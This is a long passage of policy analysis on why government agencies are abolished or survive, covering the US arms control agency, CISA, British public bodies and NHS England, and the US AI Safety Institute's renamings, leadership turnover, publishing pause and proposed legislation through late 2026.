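Helms took credit for the abolition, but he had help inside the administration. Both of Clinton's secretaries of state, Warren Christopher and Madeleine Albright, wanted to absorb the agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *'Not with a bang but a whimper'*. All four of ACDA's assistant directors had left by early 1997, and Helms's committee controlled the confirmation of replacements. Holum's advisers agreed that he should negotiate terms instead of fighting. Congress approved the merger in 1998, in the same law that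 kept USAID separate. The State Department took over the agency and its 250 employees on April 1, 1999.

### What the merger cost

Holum won promises meant to preserve an independent voice for arms control inside the State Department. An undersecretary would attend every National Security Council meeting on arms control and could disagree with the secretary of state there. The undersecretary could also write to the president through the secretary, who could add comments but had to pass the message on. ACDA's officials wanted these terms to bind later presidents, so they persuaded the White House to put the main ones in a presidential directive.

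That did little to protect them. In 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced a merger of the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. In 2008 Graham told the Senate that the administration had shown no interest in the undersecretary's separate seat or access to the president.

Graham associates the loss of the agency with policy changes under George W. Bush, including the American withdrawal from a treaty limiting missile defenses. This probably overstates the merger's effect, since Bush wanted those changes and ACDA had not always defended arms control under Reagan, when it was still independent. The State Department also negotiated the New START treaty with Russia in 2010, so the government could still make major agreements without the agency.

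Graham has a better argument about how easily a later president could reverse the damage. Iklé could rebuild ACDA in the 1970s because it still had its own statute, director and place in the government. After 1999, a president who wanted an independent adviser on arms control would have had to create the post again. Holum was optimistic about the merger but later wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* that the United States was "degrading its capability" to design and negotiate arms control agreements.

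### Security agencies that grew

Other security agencies did far better than CISA in 2025. The law that cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding cap gave ICE about $75 billion and Customs and Border Protection $64.7 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). Republicans passed that law without Democratic votes, so the increases show that a party in power will expand agencies whose work it favors, not that both parties protect security agencies. When the department's regular budget needed Democratic support in 2026, ICE received no regular appropriation, though it still had the money from 2025.

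The same department dissolved its office for countering weapons of mass destruction, a mission that few politicians would openly oppose. The program that scans vehicles for radioactive material at border crossings moved to Customs and Border Protection. The House committee worried about replacing roughly 1,400 aging detectors and asked for a plan within 90 days, but it did not try to restore the office.

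### What studies of agencies and laws add

There seems to be no published estimate of how much a security mission alone changes an agency's risk of being abolished. Lewis's result on types of work was about regulatory agencies, and he found that the risk was higher in wartime, when concern about security should be greatest.

The closest evidence on founding majorities comes from research on laws. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes a survival analysis of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, which found that repeal became more likely as voters removed the coalition that had passed a law and Congress moved to the left or right. This supports Lewis's argument about turnover, but it does not show whether a law that passed unanimously is less likely to be repealed than one that passed narrowly.

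Bipartisan votes are also too common to show which agencies are safest. Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* examined votes on all laws enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that recent laws passed with nearly as much bipartisan support as those of the 1970s. The Office of Technology Assessment also had bipartisan support at its founding. A lack of such support may still be a warning sign, since Republicans have opposed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the start. A bipartisan founding removes one reason to attack an agency, but either party can find new reasons later.

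### Who decides what counts as security

The security mission gave CISA some protection. Republicans who had voted against it changed their minds when the threat became visible, and the administration began rebuilding the agency while still trying to close the Department of Education. But the mission mostly protected functions that the people in power regarded as security, and Congress and the administration disagreed about whether that included elections. Congress's negotiators cited CISA's statutory missions to argue against staff cuts, and the House committee later used almost the same phrase to justify cutting programs and positions.

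Control of the mission also affects whether an agency's partners will work with it. NPR's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026) reports that many local officials across the political spectrum were withholding voter data and security information from the federal government because they feared the information could be used against them. New money and staff would not immediately fix this, because CISA can't help secure an election office that won't share information with it.

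As with USAID, a function is safer if the statute names it, because a general security mission lets later leaders decide what the mission covers. Where governments have renamed AI institutes around security, the change will probably protect tests for cyberattack capabilities better than research that a later government considers unrelated to security.

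## British public bodies under changing ministers

A change of governing party has had little measurable effect on British public bodies. A change of minister has mattered more, at least for the bodies that ministers can close on their own. The American evidence about statutes and turnover suggests that a change of party should put British bodies in danger, because many have no statute protecting them and a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal any statute it dislikes. Such a government can also usually pass the budget it wants, whereas Republicans in 2026 needed Democratic votes to settle CISA's budget despite holding the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

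### Why independence is harder to promise in Britain

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, explain the difference by veto players, meaning anyone who can block a change in the law. Britain has no equivalent of the American president's veto, and two large, disciplined parties have traditionally taken turns in government. O'Leary (2015), in *Agency termination in the UK*, notes that every British government since 1945 would count as unified under Carpenter and Lewis's definition. By that measure, British agencies always face the extra risk that unified government brings.

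Ministers' power to abolish regulators creates a problem for governments too. Suppose a government wants private companies to invest in water pipes. The companies will worry that once the pipes are in the ground, ministers will force prices down to please voters. The government can promise not to do this by handing control of prices to an independent regulator, but companies have little reason to believe the promise if ministers can abolish the regulator as easily as they could have cut the prices.

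### Ministers and their predecessors' agencies

The bodies most exposed to ministers are executive agencies, which run services while remaining part of a department. According to Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back?*, the plan behind them was to keep a small central civil service and give each agency as much independence as possible in deciding how to meet its objectives, including freedom over recruitment and pay. This was independence in management, not in law. A minister can normally create an executive agency without an act of Parliament, and a successor can close it in the same way. (The UK AI Security Institute, which is also part of a department, is similarly exposed.)

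*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) used survival models to study these agencies from 1989 to 2012. It tested whether the risk of closure was higher after a change of government, prime minister or departmental minister, and when the politicians overseeing an agency were not those who had created it. It concluded that ministers try to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers created, and that heavy media attention to an agency strengthens this effect.

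Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the agencies that replaced closed ones did no better than the originals. These findings fit poorly with Carpenter and Lewis's learning model, in which politicians close an agency after seeing it fail. The model could still be partly right, because an agency can meet all its targets and still have a well-publicized scandal.

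Agencies that depended less on money voted by Parliament had some protection. The American studies had not tested this, so the finding adds to the evidence from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose separate funding made it harder to close.

British ministers also change jobs often. *Truth over triumphalism* (Stein and Merry, 2026) notes that Yvette Cooper, who became health secretary in July 2026, was the sixth person in the post in four years. At that rate, an agency can lose the minister who created it within months, even if the same party stays in power.

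### Agencies that make a promise believable

Greasley and Hanretty studied 723 other bodies over the period 1985 to 2008. These included departments run by a board or an official instead of a minister, public corporations funded mainly by fees, and non-departmental public bodies, which work at a distance from ministers and may be executive bodies, advisory panels or tribunals. The study left out executive agencies, so it barely overlaps with the work of James and colleagues.

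Britain has no official list of closed agencies like the one Lewis used, so Greasley and Hanretty worked from annual directories. They treated a body as gone if it was missing from two editions in a row, then checked parliamentary records and newspapers. Their definition of termination was much broader than Lewis's and included mergers, splits, absorption by another body and privatization. They reasoned that an agency's credibility comes from its own track record, so a successor has to build it again even if its legal duties are the same. For example, when the Office of Communications (Ofcom) replaced the Independent Television Commission and four other regulators in 2003, broadcasters could no longer rely on what they knew of the old commission's habits.

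By this definition, 420 of the 723 bodies ended, half of them by the age of 10. That is about 7.4 terminations for every 100 years of agency life, compared with 3.8 in Lewis's American data. Some of the gap may come from the parliamentary system, but the British figure also counts mergers and includes many small advisory panels, which Lewis excluded.

Greasley and Hanretty also sorted the bodies by main purpose. Regulators commit the government to a set of rules. Other bodies show that decisions are fair, provide expert advice, or represent groups such as consumers. The Arts Council, for example, shows that grant decisions are fair by keeping ministers from choosing which artists get them. The two researchers coded the bodies separately, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest by discussion.

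The table shows the main results of their Cox model. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals converted from the coefficients, because the paper's own ranges for the hazard ratios contain an error. (It adds the coefficient's margin of error directly to the hazard ratio.)

| Feature | Hazard ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, compared with representation | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Fair decisions, compared with representation | 0.73 | 0.52 to 1.04 |
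| Expert advice, compared with representation | 0.76 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| Executive body or non-ministerial department, compared with advisory panel | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.70 |
| Government one standard deviation further from the founders' views | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
| Government one standard deviation further right, at average debt | 1.19 | 1.06 to 1.32 |

Regulators faced half the risk that bodies representing the public or an interest group faced. Executive bodies and non-ministerial departments had a similar advantage over advisory panels. Because the ratios multiply, an executive regulator faced about 36 percent of the risk that an expert advisory panel did.

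It is hard to tell why executive bodies have an advantage. They are usually larger and more expensive to close, and more of them are based on a statute, but Greasley and Hanretty had no reliable figures on staff or budgets and did not test legal origin separately. Their model also leaves a lot unexplained. Given two bodies chosen at random, it would correctly pick the one that lasted longer about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

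Public corporations complicate the finding that financial independence protects an agency. When new, they faced about 14 times the risk that advisory panels did, though the difference disappeared by about age five. Many were companies that the government had set up in order to sell them. The body with the highest predicted risk, a regional electricity company, was privatized after one year. An agency with its own income needs less from Parliament, but if that income is commercial, a government may be able to sell the agency.

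### Why a change of party made no difference

The most surprising result is that governments were no more likely to end an agency when its founders had held very different views. Labour did replace two bodies created by a Conservative government, the Independent Television Commission and the Office of the National Lottery, but it left many other Conservative creations alone, and Conservative governments ended some of their own.

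Greasley and Hanretty offer three possible explanations. British governments may not design agencies to serve their own party's aims, so their successors have less reason to object. Each party may avoid abolishing the other's agencies because it expects retaliation when power changes hands. Or agencies may follow a new government's wishes closely enough to make abolition unnecessary, much as American presidents could steer independent commissions without closing them.

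The estimate is fairly precise, but it comes from a period with only one change of governing party, in 1997. Greasley and Hanretty measured each government's position from its annual budget speeches, so much of the variation reflects shifts within a party. The result is therefore good evidence that gradual policy changes don't endanger agencies, but weaker evidence about what happens when a hostile government takes office.

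The politics of the government in power affected an agency's chances of survival, whoever had founded it. When public debt was low or moderate, right-wing governments ended more agencies than left-wing ones, perhaps to show voters that they were cutting the state. Left-wing governments reacted more strongly to debt, and by the model's coefficients they became the more likely to end agencies once debt passed about 43 percent of GDP. The highest debt in the data was 52.5 percent, and Britain's has since risen far above that, so we can infer little from the finding about governments today.

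The two British studies can be reconciled. A minister who wants to be known for something new has a reason to replace a predecessor's agency, even if both ministers belong to the same party. Replacing an executive agency is also quick, whereas repealing a regulator's statute takes time that a minister may not have.

### Different endings, different causes

A broad definition of termination, such as one that counts both closures and mergers, can hide opposite effects. Suppose 2 percent of agencies close each year and another 2 percent merge. A feature that halves closures but doubles mergers would raise the total from 4 to 5 percent, so a study that combined them would find that the feature raises the risk of termination.

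A competing-risks model avoids this by giving each kind of ending its own hazard rate and coefficients. An agency that merges is no longer counted among those that could close outright, just as an agency still open at the end of a study drops out of the data. Yesilkagit (2021), in *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?*, applied this method to 483 Dutch agencies founded between 1945 and 2012 and found that different kinds of ending had different causes.

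If the same is true in Britain, some of Greasley and Hanretty's estimates average together different kinds of events. They count the sale of an electricity company and the end of the Apple and Pear Research Council, which passed its work to another farming body in 2003 after a critical review, as the same kind of event. The low risk for regulators could mean that governments rarely close them, rarely merge them, or both.

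### The cull of 2010

In October 2010 a new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats announced the results of a review of 901 public bodies. The government planned to end 192 of them, merge 118 into 57 and reform another 171. O'Leary calls this possibly the largest program of its kind that any government had proposed.

The merger figure makes the change look larger than it was, because 101 of the 118 bodies were local committees that advised on the appointment of magistrates. The government wanted to reduce those committees to 48 and merge the other 17 bodies into nine.

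A body could stay only if it did precise technical work, made impartial decisions about public money, or established facts independently of politicians. A parliamentary committee found that departments had applied these three tests inconsistently and in some cases might not have applied them at all. O'Leary therefore looked for other features that predicted which bodies the government chose to keep.

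Being an advisory panel was by far the best predictor of being cut, multiplying the odds by 4.8 (95 percent range 3.3 to 6.9). If the government cut 20 percent of other bodies, for instance, that ratio would imply that it cut about 54 percent of advisory ones. O'Leary describes advisory panels as five times less likely to survive, which confuses odds with probabilities. Bodies founded under Labour were not clearly more likely to be cut than those founded under the Conservatives, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect.

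O'Leary also concludes that older bodies were more likely to survive, but the printed results seem to show the opposite. Age and advisory status both have positive coefficients, and advisory status raised the risk of being cut, so age apparently did too. If O'Leary had coded advisory status the other way around, the results would imply that the government cut most of the bodies, which it did not. Either way, each year of age changed the odds by only about 1 percent.

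Advisory panels were easy to abolish because most had no staff or offices of their own, and few people outside government would fight for the Advisory Committee on Packaging or the committee that advised on buying wine for official receptions. The Office of Technology Assessment had more defenders than these panels, but it was vulnerable for much the same reasons. Departments kept many of the closed panels going as internal groups of experts, so they still received advice, but from experts who now sat inside the department they were advising.

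The number of closures was a poor guide to savings, partly because about 65 percent of the bodies due for abolition had no separate budget. Britain's National Audit Office expected the reforms to cost more than £830 million, twice the original estimate. The government expected net savings of £2.6 billion over four years, and two proposals accounted for a third of those savings. Some duties also passed to local councils without the money to pay for them.

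### Delay and resistance

Many of the bodies were established by statute, so the government needed legislation to change them. It proposed a single law, the Public Bodies Act 2011, that would let ministers make the changes by order instead of passing a separate act for each body. Parliament passed the bill after amending it and delaying it significantly. By January 2012, 56 of the 192 bodies had closed.

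Some bodies could use the extra time to defend themselves. A 2014 study by Dommett and Skelcher, cited by Boin and colleagues, found that the defense strategies of British agencies facing closure mattered. But many bodies complained to the parliamentary committee that they had not known about the review or taken part in it, so they had little chance to make their case before ministers chose their targets.

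The Food Standards Agency survived a separate threat. Labour had created it in 2000, after a series of food scares, because the public no longer trusted a ministry that both promoted farming and policed food safety. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the new government was considering abolishing the agency. Ministers instead let it keep its work on safety but took away its responsibility for food labeling, where it had opposed retailers' interests, and for checking that food was what sellers claimed it was.

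Three years later, investigators found horse meat in ready meals sold as beef. The National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes. Greasley and Hanretty see the episode as evidence that credibility protects an agency, since abolishing the food regulator would have revived the distrust that led to its creation. But that protection was limited, because the government left the agency its name and most visible task while removing work that had annoyed an industry. This loss would not appear in a study of terminations.

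### NHS England

NHS England, which manages the English health service, had much stronger legal protection. Andrew Lansley, a Conservative health secretary, created it to distance the service's daily management from politicians. In March 2025 the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced its abolition, saying this would bring the service back under "democratic control". The Health Foundation, a charity, notes that the plan had not been in Labour's manifesto and would end a 12-year experiment with a body made independent by law.

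The decision to abolish NHS England came quickly. About six weeks earlier, the health secretary, Wes Streeting, had been talking about closer work between his civil servants and NHS England, according to Timmins in *Keir Starmer's decision to abolish NHS England is a high-risk strategy*. This could be an example of a minister replacing a predecessor's agency or of one party undoing the other's work, but one case isn't enough to tell which.

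The government did not introduce the bill needed to abolish NHS England until May 2026, 14 months after announcing the abolition. By late July, Starmer and Streeting had both left their posts, and Andy Burnham was prime minister, with Cooper as health secretary. The Institute for Government treated their plans as an open question in *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* (2026), published as the bill was returning to the Commons, but they went ahead. The bill was due to finish its Commons stages in early September, and Collis (2026), in *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control*, expected close scrutiny when the House of Lords resumed work on it on October 13. It had reached the committee stage there by late October, when the Health Foundation published its *Briefing* (2026).

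The statute therefore gave NHS England at least 19 months and a second set of ministers who could have changed their minds. In Britain, this delay may be the main protection a statute offers, but it works poorly if the reorganization starts before the law passes. Stein and Merry described the health service as midway through a major reorganization in July, when the bill was still in the Commons. By then, reversing course would have meant another upheaval. In *Abolishing NHS England won't save the NHS*, Bevan (2025) had predicted years of disruption. The Health Foundation found that recent changes had already distracted local health leaders from the government's other reforms.

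The bill would give NHS England's functions to the health secretary, along with broad new powers to direct local health bodies. It would also abolish Healthwatch, which represents patients. But according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), the government decided in October that the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates failures in patient care, would keep its current legal status. The different treatment of Healthwatch and the investigations body is consistent with Greasley and Hanretty's finding that bodies representing the public are the easiest to end. Ministers can claim to represent patients themselves more easily than they can claim to be impartial investigators of a health service they run.

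## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

In Britain, the bodies most exposed to a change of minister are those that a minister set up without an act of Parliament. The US AI Safety Institute has the same weakness because Congress never passed a law to establish it. The Biden administration announced it in the fall of 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department, so a commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. Under Trump, the center has been renamed twice, had two directors who each served briefly, and been ordered to stop publishing its reports on AI models, but it was still open in late 2026.

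### The first new name

The institute's main job was to test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It could not demand access to a model, so it depended on agreements with developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to a timeline in EA Crux Project's *US AISI*. That November, it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

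In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department had set it up and could run it without the order. But the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. NIST also lacked permanent leaders in many senior posts. By June it had an acting chief financial officer, an acting chief counsel and an acting head of its standards office, as a NIST presentation (2025) shows.

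That month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center was to be the AI industry's main government contact for testing and research. Its mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes tests for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign AI systems, looks for hidden backdoors in them, and resists foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome to American companies.

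The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* interprets the removal of "safety" from the center's name as a sign that the administration wanted lighter rules. The center stayed inside NIST and kept testing models from the same companies, so the renaming was not a termination by Lewis's definition.

The new name may have helped the center survive. Renaming a predecessor's agency is easier than closing it for a politician who wants to make a mark, and the new government can then treat the agency as its own. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes Lutnick as the center's creator. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave the center 17 assignments, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

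By March 2026 the center's listed priorities included spreading American AI through the economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). It was also looking for more experts to help with the Action Plan (Smith, 2026).

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, but Burns lasted only four days. The department said that officials had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the White House removed Burns, partly out of hostility toward Anthropic. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused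 to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Both accounts could be true if the White House made the decision and left the department to explain it.

The department's new choice was Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Fall resigned in July, after about three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios's *Scoop*. That account seems to fit poorly with the department's introduction of Fall in April, when a spokesperson praised "the scientific leadership needed to ensure America leads the world" in evaluating AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

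NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting head less than a month after starting at NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by November. Unlike the heads of CISA and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the center's director does not need Senate confirmation, so the administration can fill the post at any time.

### The order to stop publishing

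In May 2026 the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

The order directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They would also decide which models were advanced enough to qualify, and the NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting.

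A week later, the Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the order took effect. At the time, officials were growing more worried that people could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

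A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker, so there is a reasonable case for keeping some test results secret. But on July 17 the center published one more assessment, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model that anyone can download. The center found that it was probably the most capable model of that kind at its release, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. If officials were worried only about misuse, it is strange that they allowed this report. They may have been more willing to publish results about Chinese models than about American ones.

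Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had asked the administration three weeks earlier to let the center keep publishing. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Nothing suggests that the letter led to the July report. In the fall, that report was still the latest assessment in the news section of the center's page.

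The center kept testing models privately, but its results seem to have had little effect on the biggest decisions. That summer the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the center had apparently tested the model involved days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities. Yet the decision resulted from a contest for influence among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders.

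Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* is more favorable, reporting that the White House had made the center one of its main ways of judging whether a new model was a leap in ability. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the White House can value the center's technical advice and still let others decide how to use it.

### A third name and a closer link to the White House

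On September 29, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts considered the new term more aspirational than accurate. For the center, the change was mostly in wording. For example, the description of its role as industry's point of contact is the same as in 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

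The center's careers page, updated the next day, lists six teams, all marked as not hiring. NIST gives no reason for the pause, which could reflect a shortage of money, the lack of a permanent director or a decision to keep the center small. One team still takes research fellows through a National Academies program.

In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. By early December this new White House group had given the leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The center was no longer the obvious part of the government for a company to consult about AI safety.

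In November the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), relied on two former government officials who did not want to be named. Critics worried that the White House might change or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, said she hoped the government would leave such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but pointed to the new Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had requested from outside science advisers.

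The arrangement takes away little legal independence, because the center had almost none. Officially it reports to NIST's director, who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. But it might lose the practical distance that comes from working inside a scientific laboratory. The publishing pause makes the critics' concern more serious. Without published results to compare with what the White House said about a model, outsiders would have no easy way to tell whether someone had changed a finding. The more optimistic view also has some support, since the center's biggest problem that summer was that powerful people could ignore it.

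### Money and the bill to put the center into law

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The wording "up to" doesn't guarantee a minimum. Transformer puts the year's total at about $15 million, because the center also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology. Even with the loan, the center had less than the Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 budget of $22 million, before adjusting for inflation. Britain spends several times as much on its own institute.

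In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the center a basis in statute. He introduced it with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three other Republicans, including Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026)). The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later, on June 25, according to House Science Committee Republicans. The bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would have let it keep the initials it was using at the time.

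In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin argued for the bill as a way to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks and stay ahead of China. Republicans who dislike regulation can accept these arguments, which may explain why every Republican on the committee voted for a body founded under Biden.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. He said it was not yet possible to know how much the center needed. Babin also wanted a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Transformer reports that House rules prevented the bill from authorizing more than a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit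 on how many technical experts the center could hire. Congress would still have to appropriate any authorized money each year.

Transformer argues that the bill would protect the center from political influence and stop a hostile administration from easily abolishing it. The second claim is better supported. A statute would prevent a commerce secretary from simply closing the center. But the Commerce Department could still have left the top job empty, paused hiring and stopped the reports in 2026, unless the law specifically required otherwise. The Justice Department relied on the lack of such requirements when it defended the closure of USAID.

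The administration would also continue to choose the center's director under at least one version of the plan. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes an older bipartisan bill whose text Obernolte included in a larger draft law on AI. Under that bill, the commerce secretary, who controls the center's parent department, would appoint the director.

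Some lawmakers wondered whether the center belonged in NIST. The text published by the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a study of moving it to another part of the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there, though the phrase "If the Secretary conducts the study" suggests that the study is optional. According to Transformer, members also discussed moving the center to the departments of Energy, State or War (formerly Defense), because Commerce's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with AI safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

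The bill then stalled. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still lists the committee's approval as the latest action. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

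Congress had not settled the center's budget for fiscal 2027 by early December either. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that its proposed budget for NIST would support AI research, among other fields. Until the Senate and House agree on a final bill, stopgap laws will probably keep the center's funding near the 2026 level.

### What the larger AI bills would do

Other proposals would give the center, or a new body beside it, powers closer to a regulator's. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act in the spring of 2026. LawAI, an AI law research group, explains that it would give the center $100 million a year, move it out of NIST and have it license private auditors to check the largest AI developers. The draft lost most Democrats' support because it would also have overridden many state AI laws. In July the two sponsors and several colleagues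 introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that were in Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

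| Proposal | Who would test or audit models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent organizations | Could block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Could set safety standards and limit how fast a model's abilities grow |

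The SAFE AI Act would help the center the most. It would let the center require companies to keep the growth of their models' abilities within set limits and to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these requirements could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But only one Republican has backed the bill, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Congress could also replace the center with a larger regulator and move the center's staff into it. The center would end as an organization while its work continued, much as the National Biological Service's did in 1996. Its testers would probably gain authority, but they would have to compete with auditors, lawyers and inspectors for the regulator's money.

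How much a new role protects the center depends on the details. A legally required test might protect it much as required cost estimates helped protect the Congressional Budget Office in 1995. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, analyzes a framework in which a company could release its model anyway if the center missed a deadline. A hostile administration could then make the requirement meaningless by keeping the center too small to finish its tests on time. The paper makes the related point that the rule would matter only if the center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release.

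The center could also lose some of its industry support if it gained more authority. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits in the Great American AI Act could put companies' trade secrets and private records at risk. The center has faced less opposition so far partly because no company has to work with it.

### Who has defended the center

The most valuable supporters are AI companies, because they let the center test their models. In early June 2026, days before news of the publishing pause, OpenAI also asked policymakers to strengthen the center and give it more money and support. The administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer before approving it, and restricted Anthropic's models. Developers facing decisions like these have a practical reason to support the center, since they might prefer a technical review with known rules to a contest among presidential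 advisers.

Senators from both parties have pressed the administration. Besides Budd, five Democrats, including Mark Warner of Virginia, demanded answers in August about what they considered its unpredictable treatment of new models (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published that month by Senator Gillibrand's office, argues that a rigorous and predictable review of advanced models "requires a statutory framework". These letters were not binding, and the publishing pause was still in place in November.

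Research groups have mainly supplied analysis and public criticism. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, for example, argued that the United States should be able to do the kind of testing Britain does, since the leading AI companies are American. Such groups can help write a bill, but like the scientific societies that defended the Office of Technology Assessment, they have few votes to offer a member of Congress.

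### Why the center was still open

The administration weakened the center by stopping most of its public reports, leaving it without a permanent director and giving related work to other bodies. The center has also lost staff and is not hiring, though it is unclear how much of that was deliberate. But the administration did not use the harshest methods of hollowing out an agency. There was no mass layoff like the one attempted at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and no one canceled the center's appropriation. In July 2026 it still employed some of the strongest AI experts in the government, including Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

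The publishing pause was deliberate, but much of the rest looks more like neglect and infighting than a plan to dismantle the center. The administration could have closed it in 2025, when it had no statutory basis and few defenders in Congress, but Lutnick gave it a new mission instead. This fits Bednar and Lewis's view that neglect is the normal choice.

The center probably survived its first year and a half under Trump because the administration had its own uses for it, especially measuring Chinese AI and finding security risks. The center was also cheap and could not force companies to do anything, so people who disliked its work had little reason to fight over it. Congress's support probably does not explain its survival, because the committee vote came only in June 2026.

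The companies' cooperation mattered too, but it gives them power over the center. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped sharing their unreleased models, the center could still test Chinese models that anyone can download, but it could no longer check American models for dangerous abilities before release.

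## AI institutes in Britain and other countries

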